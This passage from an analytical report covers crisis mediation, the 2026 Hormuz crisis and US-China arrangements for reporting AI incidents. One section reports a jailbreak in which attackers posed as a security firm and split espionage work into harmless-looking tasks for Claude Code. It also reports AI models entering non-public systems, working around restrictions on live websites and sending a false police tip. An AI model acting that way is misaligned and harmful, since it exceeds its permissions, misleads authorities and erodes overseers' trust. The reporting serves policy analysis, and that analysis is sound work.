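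Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, analyzed crises from 1918 to 2001 and concluded that mediation helps governments reach a settlement in the short term but can leave them with a less durable one than they would have reached alone. A mediator's rewards and threats create artificial reasons to agree, which disappear as the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change.

Suppose two states dispute a waterway worth 100 a year. Each is overconfident and expects to gain 55 a year by fighting, after subtracting its losses. An equal split would give each 50, so neither accepts it. If a mediator pays each side 10 a year for as long as the peace holds, the split is worth 60 to each, and both accept. If the payments stop, each again expects more from fighting than from the split. The peace then lasts only if the states have become less optimistic about war in the meantime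 or have gained something new to lose.

Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, found that manipulation was the most effective of three mediation styles at producing a formal agreement and calming the crisis, while facilitation was the most effective at reducing tension for good. Wilkenfeld and Quinn likewise conclude that heavy use of leverage does little or nothing to resolve the underlying conflict. Facilitation may do better on lasting tension partly because governments that need only a messenger were already closer to agreement, and researchers can control for only some of that difference.

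None of this is a strong argument for leaving a dangerous crisis alone. According to The National's review of Beardsley's later book, *The Mediation Dilemma*, he concedes that mediation can be the better choice even where it makes a long peace less likely. A settlement that may fail in five years is clearly better than a war this month. Beardsley's result is best read as a warning to make good use of those years.

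### Who could mediate over AI?

A mediator needs standing with both sides, and this condition looks hardest to meet in a dispute between the United States and China. Both have vetoes in the Security Council, as all four powers did in the Berlin crisis, and Wilkenfeld and Quinn cite other scholars' advice that the UN should not mediate when its powerful members are on opposite sides. No outside government has the leverage over either country that Washington had over Britain in 1956, which rules out most manipulation. A mediator could still carry messages, draft terms and take the blame for them, and several middle-sized states could do this. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 should be able to carry messages without a third party, much as Jessup and Malik did, but it could not do the other two jobs.

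The company that built the agent would hold the logs and have its own reasons, including lawsuits, for keeping quiet. It isn't a proxy, because Country A did not send it, but like a proxy it would complicate matters by adding another party with narrow interests.

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, whose work Wilkenfeld and Quinn cite, argue that mediation is poorly suited to cyber incidents, partly because a government that chooses a cyberattack over a military one is already showing restraint. That reasoning doesn't apply if the hospital deaths were an accident, because then no government made that choice, and Country B would see dead patients whether an accident or an attack killed them.

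The mediator would also need a way to check compliance. In Berlin this was easy, since trains either arrived or did not. In Istanbul, inspectors could open a ship's hold. In the hospital case, a neutral laboratory could examine the logs and run the agent on a replica of the hospital's network to see whether a routine maintenance job would set it off again. It could confirm that particular accounts and servers had been shut down, but not that no copy was running elsewhere, because software can be copied without anything going missing. A workable deal would therefore have to rest on visible acts, such as handing over evidence, closing accounts and paying compensation, and leave Country B free to act against any copy it found later.

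Time is the hardest to supply. Jessup and Malik needed eleven weeks, and the grain deal came five months after the invasion. Pearson's force was quicker, going from a resolution to a worked-out plan in two days. Hammarskjöld could move that fast because the UN already had military observers in Jerusalem under a Canadian general, Eedson Burns. Burns took command of the new force and began planning it with the officers he had. The equivalent for an AI crisis would be for both governments to agree in advance on a team of investigators, which records companies must keep, and who may read them.

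## What did the Hormuz crisis of 2026 show when all three brakes were present?

The Hormuz crisis is the best recent test of whether mutual costs, deadlines and mediators together act as brakes on escalation. Both sides bore heavy costs, the crisis ran through a series of deadlines, and Pakistan, Qatar and Oman could all talk to both Washington and Tehran from the start. But it was an uneven contest between a superpower and a regional power without nuclear weapons, and it began with a war instead of leading up to one.

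### From the air strikes to the ceasefire

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases. Its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which runs Iran's missiles and fast attack boats, radioed ships that none could pass the Strait of Hormuz. The strait lies between Iran and Oman and is 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest.

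The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned President Trump that Iran might close the strait. Trump thought Iran would probably give in first, and that the US military could reopen the strait if Iran did close it. Katharina Klotz's argument that Hormuz gave Iran a deterrent therefore did not hold in its first test, because a threat deters leaders only if they expect it to harm them.

Iran needed little force to close the strait. Insurers withdrew their cover from 5 March, most shipowners stayed away, and tanker traffic fell almost to zero. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, passed $100 a barrel on 8 March and later peaked at $126. International Energy Agency members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their reserves, about four days of world consumption. Meanwhile, Iran let through ships from friendly countries such as China and India, and charged some other ships up to $2 million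 each.

On 25 March Pakistan delivered a 15-point American proposal to Tehran. Iran rejected it and replied with five points of its own, including recognition of its sovereignty over the strait. Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants and bridges unless it reopened the strait, and on 7 April warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight". That day both governments accepted a two-week ceasefire arranged by Pakistan, and it took effect on 8 April.

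### Two blockades at once

Within hours Israel launched its heaviest strikes of the war on Lebanon, where it was fighting Hezbollah, an armed movement backed by Iran. Pakistan's prime minister said the ceasefire covered Lebanon, but the Israeli and American leaders said it did not. Iran stopped the ships again. Talks in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April, where Vice President JD Vance led the American side, ended without agreement.

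Trump then announced a blockade. In Axios' *Trump announces naval blockade on Iran after peace talks collapse* (2026), a senior American official explained the aim: "We want to take this card from the Iranians." From 13 April the US Navy stopped ships travelling to or from Iranian ports. Tankers now needed Iran's permission to sail to Kuwait and American permission to sail to Iran.

On 17 April, after a truce in Lebanon, Iran declared the strait open. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump celebrated, but minutes later wrote that the blockade would continue until Iran made a deal that also covered its nuclear programme. Iran closed the strait again the next day, after only 13 tankers had passed. On 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely and kept the blockade.

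The US Navy began escorting merchant ships out of the Gulf on 4 May. Iran had called this a breach of the ceasefire, and several ships came under attack in two days. Trump then paused the operation, citing progress in the talks, and the IRGC's navy promised safe passage, as Michigan Public's *Iran's Revolutionary Guard says ships can now pass through the Strait* (2026) reported. On 8 May Iran seized another tanker.

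The first blockade ended on 18 June, though some accounts give 29 May, based on a post in which Trump wrote that it "will now be lifted". Shortly before the post, according to The Maritime Executive, US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American military headquarters for the Middle East, had described enforcement as ongoing, with 115 ships turned back. China Daily's *Iran* (2026) reports that Iranian sailors were still receiving American warnings a day after the post. Between 8 and 10 June, American aircraft disabled three more tankers, killing three Indian sailors on one of them. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces to Resume Naval Blockade Against Iran* (2026) gives the 18 June date, and Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Officially Ends Maritime Blockade of Iran and Declares Hormuz Open*, quotes the announcement that all enforcement had ceased. By then American forces had turned back more than 140 ships and disabled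 nine.

### The June memorandum

The blockade ended because Washington agreed to lift it in exchange for Iran ending its threats to shipping. However, an American official told Al-Monitor (2026) that reopening the strait would "take time". Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. By 1 July Brent crude had fallen below $72 a barrel.

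On 20 June Iran said it had closed the strait again because Israel was still striking Lebanon. The US military denied that the strait was closed. A week later, a maritime information centre overseen by the US Navy announced a wider route near the Omani coast, which challenged Iran's control. Iran insisted that ships use routes it had approved. After attacks on two ships in late June, American forces struck Iranian missile, drone and radar sites. Projectiles then hit three tankers on 6 and 7 July, including one carrying Qatari gas. The United States restored the oil sanctions it had lifted under the memorandum and bombed more Iranian military sites. The truce collapsed on 8 July, three weeks after the signing, and the blockade resumed on 14 July.

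### July to December

The second round has lasted much longer than the first. On 5 September, after the IRGC fired ballistic missiles at an American aircraft carrier and a destroyer and missed, American forces wrecked three Iranian tankers. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised to answer any attack on two American ships by "taking out three of yours" (CENTCOM, 2026). If Iran had adopted the same rule, each round would have been half as large again as the one before, growing from two ships to 15 after five rounds. In Richardson's terms, that is a loop with a factor of 1.5, which never settles. Iran did not adopt the rule, and mostly attacked merchant ships.

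The number of merchant ships attacked shows how the violence rose and fell. The counts are compiled from shipping reports and are minimums, because many crews report nothing. The last two counts come from different tallies.

| Month in 2026 | Ships attacked | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| March | 27 | Full-scale air war |
| April | 7 | Ceasefire, then the first US blockade |
| May | 9 | Escorts begin and stop |
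| June | 3 | Memorandum signed |
| July | 12 | Truce collapses, second US blockade |
| August | 11 | Mediation by Oman and Qatar |
| September | 13 | Talks on a phased deal |
| October | over 30 | Oil exports recover |
| November | 17 | The US widens its blockade |

In late September, negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait, the United States would lift its blockade, and Iran might regain access to frozen assets. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) cites six Iranian, regional and Western sources who said neither side wanted to give up its leverage first. Trump rejected an Iranian plan sent through Qatar.

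Oil was moving again by then. In the week to 18 October the Middle East exported more than 24 million barrels a day, above the pre-war average of 23.3 million. About 14 million of these went through Hormuz, 82 per cent of the pre-war flow. But total ship traffic through the strait was still about 70 per cent lower than before the war. Abu Dhabi's state oil company was running shuttle tankers through the strait and loading their oil onto larger ships outside it, and Saudi Arabia was sending oil through a pipeline to the Red Sea.

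On 4 December Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The second blockade had by then turned back 163 ships. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once Israel had a new government. The same day an American F-16 went down over the strait, apparently because another American aircraft targeted it by mistake, and a drone boat rescued the pilot. ABC News' *Ball in America's court, Araghchi says amid stalled peace talks* (2026) describes stalled talks and continuing strikes, though the fighting remains less intense than it was early on.

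### Did the costs restrain anyone?

The war quickly became expensive, but countries that were not fighting bore much of the cost. By early May it had added more than €30 billion to the European Union's fuel bill. Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates lost export revenue. American drivers paid more for petrol, but American fuel exporters earned about $50 billion more between the start of the war and 8 May than in the same period of 2025. Iran's fuel revenue also rose.

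The first round fits the idea that falling markets make the White House back down. The S&P 500 index of American shares hit its low on 30 March, and the ceasefire came nine days later. By late July the truce had ended and Brent crude was back near $100, but the index was 17 per cent above that low. The International Monetary Fund judged that demand driven by AI was offsetting much of the oil shock. Trump's thinking can't be inferred from share prices, but if they were part of the brake, it was weaker the second time. A crisis over AI itself might hit markets harder, because it would threaten the investment that supported share prices in 2026.

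Iran suffered more, and for longer. The Pentagon estimated that Iran lost $4.8 billion in oil revenue between 13 April and 1 May, about $270 million a day and roughly half of what Trump had claimed. In October Cooper put the exports stopped by the blockade at $25 billion, which gives almost the same daily rate if he meant only the second blockade. Both figures come from the blockading side, but Iran's central bank governor said in August that oil exports had effectively stopped, and inflation reached 70 per cent by September.

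In response, Iran became more willing to discuss a phased deal and attacked more ships. The losses also gave Trump a reason to wait. On 3 December he praised a blockade that worked "without even using major force", according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*, and argued that the United States did not need a deal. A government that mainly watches its rival's losses grow may hold out for better terms.

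### Did the deadlines?

Trump's ultimatum of 7 April seems the most likely to have worked, since a ceasefire followed the same day. But Pakistan had already been negotiating for two weeks, and the deadline did nothing to settle the terms. Iran published several slightly different versions of its plan, and the governments immediately disagreed about Lebanon. As in the bargaining experiments, the deadline affected when the two sides agreed more than what they agreed on.

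The next deadline was the ceasefire's expiry after two weeks. Trump removed it the day before, which avoided a return to bombing but left neither side with a date by which to offer anything. The June memorandum set a 60-day limit, ending on 16 August, but incidents at sea caused the truce to collapse on its 21st day, with time left to negotiate.

Outsiders also misjudged Iran's private deadline. An analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, warned that if the blockade had not ended by 26 April, Iran would run out of storage and risk permanent damage to its oil wells. Iran did not give in by then, and the blockade lasted until June. In September, Trump suggested that a deal might follow the congressional elections of 3 November, which gave both sides a reason to wait. The day before the vote, Iran was offering to reopen the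 strait within two days if Washington met its conditions, according to Euronews' *Iran says it can reopen Hormuz in two days* (2026). A month later, the strait had not reopened.

### Did the mediators?

Mediators did more than the other two brakes. Pakistan arranged the ceasefire that ended the heaviest bombing, and according to Pakistani sources it also talked Iran out of retaliating for Israel's strikes on Lebanon that night. Shipping reports list only one Iranian attack on a merchant ship between 15 May and the signing of the June memorandum, but attacks resumed about a week after the signing. Oman kept mediating at technical and political levels even after Trump declared the ceasefire over in July, according to The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026).

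The mediators had less success in binding everyone who could break a deal. Israel was fighting in Lebanon under its own reading of the ceasefire, and Iran twice gave Israel's strikes there as its reason for stopping ships. In June the two governments could not agree on whether the strait was open. Qatar, one of the mediators, had good reason to want a settlement but little power to impose one. Attackers hit its gas carriers in July and again on 30 October, the second time just after Iranian officials had been in Doha for talks.

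A compromise on the main dispute did exist. *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open* (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026) reported that Oman and Qatar were trying to broker one in July, but that Iran still wanted ships to use a route under its control. By August Washington seemed ready to let Iran and Oman manage the strait together, hoping Iran would give way on its nuclear programme, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026). The harder problem was that neither side trusted the other to keep its word. The sources in MarineLink's report wanted concessions that would last, because the June understanding had not. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complained on 6 December that there was "no trust" and that the Americans had broken off every negotiation by starting a war or violating an agreement.

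An AI crisis could also involve a party in Israel's position. If Country A and Country B agreed on a pause after the hospital deaths, an ally of either country, or a company with a copy of the agent, could cause the next incident without being part of the agreement.

### The Tanker War of 1984–88

American and Iranian forces had fought over the same waters before. In 1984, during the Iran-Iraq War, Iraq began regularly attacking tankers carrying Iranian oil. Iraq exported much of its own oil by pipeline, so Iran retaliated against ships trading with Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which were helping Iraq. Lloyd's of London estimated that the attacks damaged 546 merchant ships and killed about 430 sailors. That is roughly ten ships a month, compared with at least 14 a month from March to October 2026. The 2026 crisis had killed 24 seafarers by early December.

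Kuwait asked for protection, and in July 1987 the US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers that now flew the American flag. One of them, the *Bridgeton*, struck a mine on the first convoy. In April 1988 a mine nearly sank an American frigate, and four days later the US Navy destroyed two Iranian oil platforms and several Iranian vessels. On 3 July the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while skirmishing with Iranian boats, mistook a civilian airliner, Iran Air flight 655, for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

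Two weeks later Iran accepted a ceasefire that the UN Security Council had demanded a year earlier, and the fighting with Iraq stopped on 20 August. Some Iranian leaders thought the United States had shot down the airliner deliberately and was entering the war on Iraq's side, so the accident may have helped to end the war. But Iran was also losing ground to Iraq and running short of money and volunteers, and the same accident in 1984 might well have led it to retaliate.

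In the 1980s, the Security Council's terms were ready when Iran became willing to stop fighting, which is one reason to keep mediators working during a stalemate. In most other ways, 2026 does not fit the hopeful comparison with the 1980s. Iran needed the strait for its own exports then, and ships kept using it throughout the war. In 2026, Iran could close it to others while its own tankers sailed, at least until the American blockade. The United States was also protecting neutral ships in somebody else's war in the 1980s, so it could leave when that war ended.

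### Traps and cheap moves

Robert Pape, a University of Chicago political scientist who has long studied bombing campaigns, describes an escalation trap. Bombs hit their targets, but the enemy does not give in. The attacker must then accept an embarrassing failure or hit harder, and tends to hit harder, while the weaker side spreads the conflict to places where it has an advantage. The trap describes March and early April 2026 well. The opening strikes killed Iran's leader, Iran closed the strait, and Trump moved from declaring victory to threatening power plants. It fits the following months less well. A blockade is a step down from bombing, and Trump paused the escort operation after two days instead of expanding it.

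On another reading, both governments are trapped. The strait was open before the war, so if Washington makes concessions to reopen it, it will have fought a war to end up worse off. The closure is Iran's main leverage, so if Iran gives it up first, it has little left to trade for sanctions relief. Each side applies more pressure to get out, which makes it harder for the other to concede. This reading predicts a long stalemate with bursts of violence, which fairly describes the period since July. But the June memorandum did get both sides out for a few weeks, so they cannot have been as trapped as this reading implies.

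A third argument builds on Klotz's concession that a blockade takes little to start and is easy to reverse. The easier a move is to undo, the more often a government will try it, and every attempt gives the other side something to retaliate against. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government loses 5 for each week it closes a strait, and that there is a 10 per cent chance the rival will give way at once, which would be worth 100. If the government can reopen the strait after a week, the expected value of trying is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If it has to keep the strait closed for ten weeks, the expected value is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35. In 2026, Iran announced a closure in March, April, June and July, and the United States imposed its blockade twice.

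However, the closures were harder to reverse than they looked. Iran could declare the strait open in a day, but shipowners and insurers decided when ships would sail. According to one report in April, Iran had lost track of some of the mines it had laid, and American contractors later dealt with more than 100 suspected mines. A government that expects to undo a closure in two days may find that the damage lasts for months.

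Cutting off a rival's access to rented computing power would be a similar move in an AI crisis. In principle a government could reverse it in a day, but customers who have moved to another supplier may never return. An AI agent that copies itself would be more like the mines, because a government trying to recall it might not know where all the copies were.

### The case that the crisis did limit itself

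Nine months of attacks did not bring in another great power. China buys more Iranian oil than anyone else and condemned the American blockade, but it did not send warships to break it. Washington and Beijing extended their tariff truce and agreed to set up an AI incident channel in September, while the United States was blockading Iran. Russia also condemned the blockade, and had earned over $15 billion more from fuel exports by May. The United States and Iran also kept their fighting below its March level. In early November American forces struck sites near the strait after Iran fired at one of their aircraft, and neither side went further.

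Trade adapted as well. CENTCOM says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships carrying 2 billion barrels of oil out of the Gulf. World growth slowed less than many people feared in March.

This is a serious argument, and anyone who predicted in March that the closure would lead to a world war was wrong. But the restraint of China and Russia is weak evidence about an AI crisis between great powers. Neither had much reason to fight, because Iran let many Chinese ships through and Russia was making money. In a confrontation over AI between the United States and China, the great powers themselves would have the grievance.

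The recovery of trade limited the harm, but it also reduced the pressure on Washington to settle and weakened Iran's leverage. Attacks on ships peaked in October, as American escorts took more tankers along the southern side of the strait. Maritime analysts thought Iran was attacking more because it was losing control. Shipping costs stayed high, with a supertanker's voyage from the Gulf to China costing about $37 a barrel. The conflict also spread within the region. Iran struck American bases in Jordan, a drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, and by December the Saudi-backed government in Yemen was fighting the Houthis, who are allied with Iran.

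### Which outcome does it fit?

From 28 February to 8 April the United States, Israel and Iran were at war by any definition, and the closure of the strait was part of that war. For about three weeks in June and July the crisis looked settled, because the United States had lifted its blockade and Iran had agreed to let ships pass. But Iran announced a new closure three days after the signing, and the United States reimposed its blockade 26 days after lifting it, so the crisis failed the test of a year without renewed measures.

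Since July the crisis has been best described as a recurrence, because the same governments have resumed the same dispute after a truce. The measures have kept growing, so the stalemate is not a freeze, even though the fighting has stayed below its early level. In November the United States threatened ships that take on Iranian cargo at sea and set up a task force against arms shipments over Iran's land borders. Iran has extended its attacks to waters near Qatar and the Emirates. Full-scale war could also return if Israel resumes its strikes.

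If both governments lifted every measure this month, nobody could call the crisis settled by the one-year test until December 2027.

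## How have governments reacted to AI incidents so far?

Since late 2025, governments have responded to several AI incidents, mostly by complaining, asking questions and promising new rules. None of the incidents led to anything like the Hormuz crisis. This is only mild evidence that an AI crisis would limit itself, because the incidents did little harm and only one involved a rival state.

### Three incidents

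In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, noticed suspicious use of its programming agent, Claude Code. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributed the activity with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the job into tasks that each looked harmless. They targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

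Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities. It told the public on 13 November. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case and that China opposed hacking. A US House committee asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify. The trade truce that Trump and Xi had reached two weeks earlier survived. Governments have spied on one another's computers for decades, and Washington and Beijing seem to have treated this episode as another case of it.

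In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service (Medicare is the country's public health insurance). This happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Australian government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning a crackdown on AI, Information Age reported.

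On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described a set of unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, in July, a small Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police objected more to the two months Anthropic took to find and report it.

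| | Espionage, 2025 | Medicare, 2026 | Philadelphia, 2026 | Hospital case (imagined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Rivals | Allies | Same country | Rivals |
| Known harm | Break-ins at a few organisations | No patient records, as far as OpenAI knows | One false tip | Deaths |
| When the authorities learned | Within about ten days of detection | About three months later | About two months later | At once |
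| Who told them | The company | The company | The company | Their own hospitals |

Australia had no reason to suspect that Washington had sent the agent, and as an ally it could complain through ordinary channels. Restraint was also easy because the Australian government and the Philadelphia police learned what had happened only after the incident was over, and were given an explanation at the same time. Country B, by contrast, would have dead patients, no explanation and possibly an agent still running.

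These companies took months to notice or report what their own models had done. A government could similarly face a rival's accusation about an agent it had never heard of, and its honest denial would sound like a lie. The companies found these three cases and chose to disclose them, so nobody can say how typical they are.

### How Claude Mythos led to talks

The AI event that most changed diplomacy in 2026 was a warning that did no damage itself. On 7 April Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model publicly. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart talks between Washington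 and Beijing. Glasswing grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, see signs that the two governments' fears were converging. Mythos appears to have pushed the Trump administration towards an executive order on overseeing the most advanced models. China had already listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics in its 2025 national emergency plan, and Xi had called for systems to deal with "technological loss of control".

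After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The timing supports the view that Mythos caused this. But leaders also need something to announce at summits, and the two governments had already tried AI talks once, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said Washington wanted AI on the September agenda because it feared losing the race, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. That cannot explain an agreement made in May, but it might explain some of the American urgency in September.

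Neither government stopped confronting the other in the meantime. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, around the May summit, Washington put sanctions on three Chinese firms whose satellite images had helped Iran strike American forces. In a memo, the White House also accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards released three days earlier. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from the public altogether. Washington later lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but limited Mythos, the stronger model, to approved American users, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount.

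The alarm over Mythos made the US government more willing to talk to Beijing about hackers who threatened both countries, but also more determined to keep the model out of Chinese hands.

### The September agreement and Shenzhen

On 20 September, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York, Bessent proposed that the United States and China tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty. The American side kept controls on chips and chipmaking equipment out of the talks, although reopening them was Beijing's top priority. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade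 consultations.

Within a week the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, a further meeting by November and a channel for incidents, according to both the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

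Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement resembles Biden and Xi's 2024 statement about keeping humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander note that each side held to that policy for its own reasons and did not make it depend on the other.

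The Shenzhen meeting was friendlier than the policies around it. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. In the interview where Bessent praised the military understanding, he also said American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes Xi meeting Trump at the airport, an honour Xi had never before given a foreign leader. Such warmth may help in a crisis while both men are in office. Trump seemed to think so, telling Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

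### What the channel lacks

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that when the leaders announced the channel, it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not specify who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

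The American and Chinese governments may not even be referring to the same systems. The American government now uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Chinese statements refer to AI. An official deciding whether to send an alert about a misbehaving maintenance agent could reasonably wonder whether it counts as super intelligence.

The threshold for alerts matters more than the name. Karson and Koh would limit alerts to sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property so severely that it requires an urgent, large-scale response. That would cover the hospital case but probably exclude all three real incidents, so the two governments would have had no practice. A lower threshold would give them practice, but it would also produce many alerts about minor incidents, and the governments would be somewhat reluctant to admit to problems so often.

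Governments can also use a direct channel to share only what they know. Karson and Koh say that the American and Chinese domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped, but they would set up the channel anyway, since waiting for better systems might take too long. In a case like the Medicare one, American officials could warn Beijing about an American company's agent only after the company had discovered the incident and told someone in Washington.

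In an invented example, Country B thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Country A would send a prompt alert after 90 per cent of accidents and, as a cover story, after 30 per cent of attacks. An alert then lowers Country B's estimate of an attack from 50 to 25 per cent, while silence raises it to 88 per cent. If Country A's companies report so slowly that its government hears of only 30 per cent of accidents in time, alerts become as common after attacks as after accidents and give Country B no information. The worst case is that Country B still expects prompt alerts, because it will then take silence after an accident as strong evidence of an attack. An alert channel that depends on slow companies could therefore be more dangerous than none, unless both sides understand how little they can infer from silence.

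### Proposals for the channel

The most detailed hotline design comes from Karson and Koh, who work on China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argue that the existing lines are inadequate because the Defense Telephone Link between the US and Chinese militaries needs 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, and nobody on either end of the older Beijing–Washington hotline has the expertise to judge what an AI incident means.

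Under the proposal, civilian agencies in the United States and China would share a voluntary channel, and officials would use it routinely between emergencies to keep it working. The State Department could lead for the United States, with technical knowledge from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI companies. China's foreign ministry could work in the same way with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's chief AI regulator. Alerts would contain technical facts in an agreed format. The channel would cover criminal misuse, malfunctions, stolen models and loss of control over AI systems, but not attacks that one government blames on the other.

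Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum around such a line. Officials would agree on definitions, share information regularly, write alert procedures and review each incident afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft. They conclude from it that such forums last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them.

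Experts disagree about how much else to attach. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two governments could define red lines, for instance on cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious at this stage. They want technical experts from both countries to compare tests and safeguards without bargaining, so that neither government makes its own precautions depend on the other's. They say the 2024 Geneva meeting failed because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to trade.

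The argument for a modest start seems sound, because an alert is useful even between governments that agree on nothing else. But the exchange of best practices that MacCarthy and Schonander propose would do little in the hospital case. Country B would need to know which accounts to block that night, and the two governments would have to negotiate a procedure for sharing that information.

### Objections

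Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May that China might not be a trustworthy partner and that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. A narrow channel largely avoids the risk of theft, because officials can report that an agent is attacking hospital networks, and how to recognise it, without revealing how to build it. Trust is harder, since a guilty government could use the channel to deny everything. Country B would therefore need to check an alert against other evidence, as it would without a channel.

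Karson and Koh also worry that Beijing might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear AI incidents about equally, so that neither thinks it is doing the other a favour. This protection could weaken if one country came to depend on AI much more than the other.

The objection best supported by history is that China might not answer a hotline. Nobody picked up when Washington called after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence line went unused during the crises over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. After the Pelosi visit, Beijing also cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement that Godek and Elmgren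 use as their model. A civilian line might be less affected, as Karson and Koh hope, but a government could also leave it unanswered to show its anger.

The proposals also exclude attacks that one state blames on another, though Country B would be most alarmed by the possibility of such an attack. The exclusion makes sense, because a channel that allowed accusations would soon be used for nothing else. But Country B would not know whether its incident was an attack or an accident, so the two governments would have to agree that an alert about an unexplained incident commits neither side to calling it an accident.

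China sees the bilateral talks as only part of the answer. Its foreign ministry said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Australia's experience partly supports that view, because a direct line of communication between the United States and China would not have helped Australia.

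### Do disasters bring governments together?

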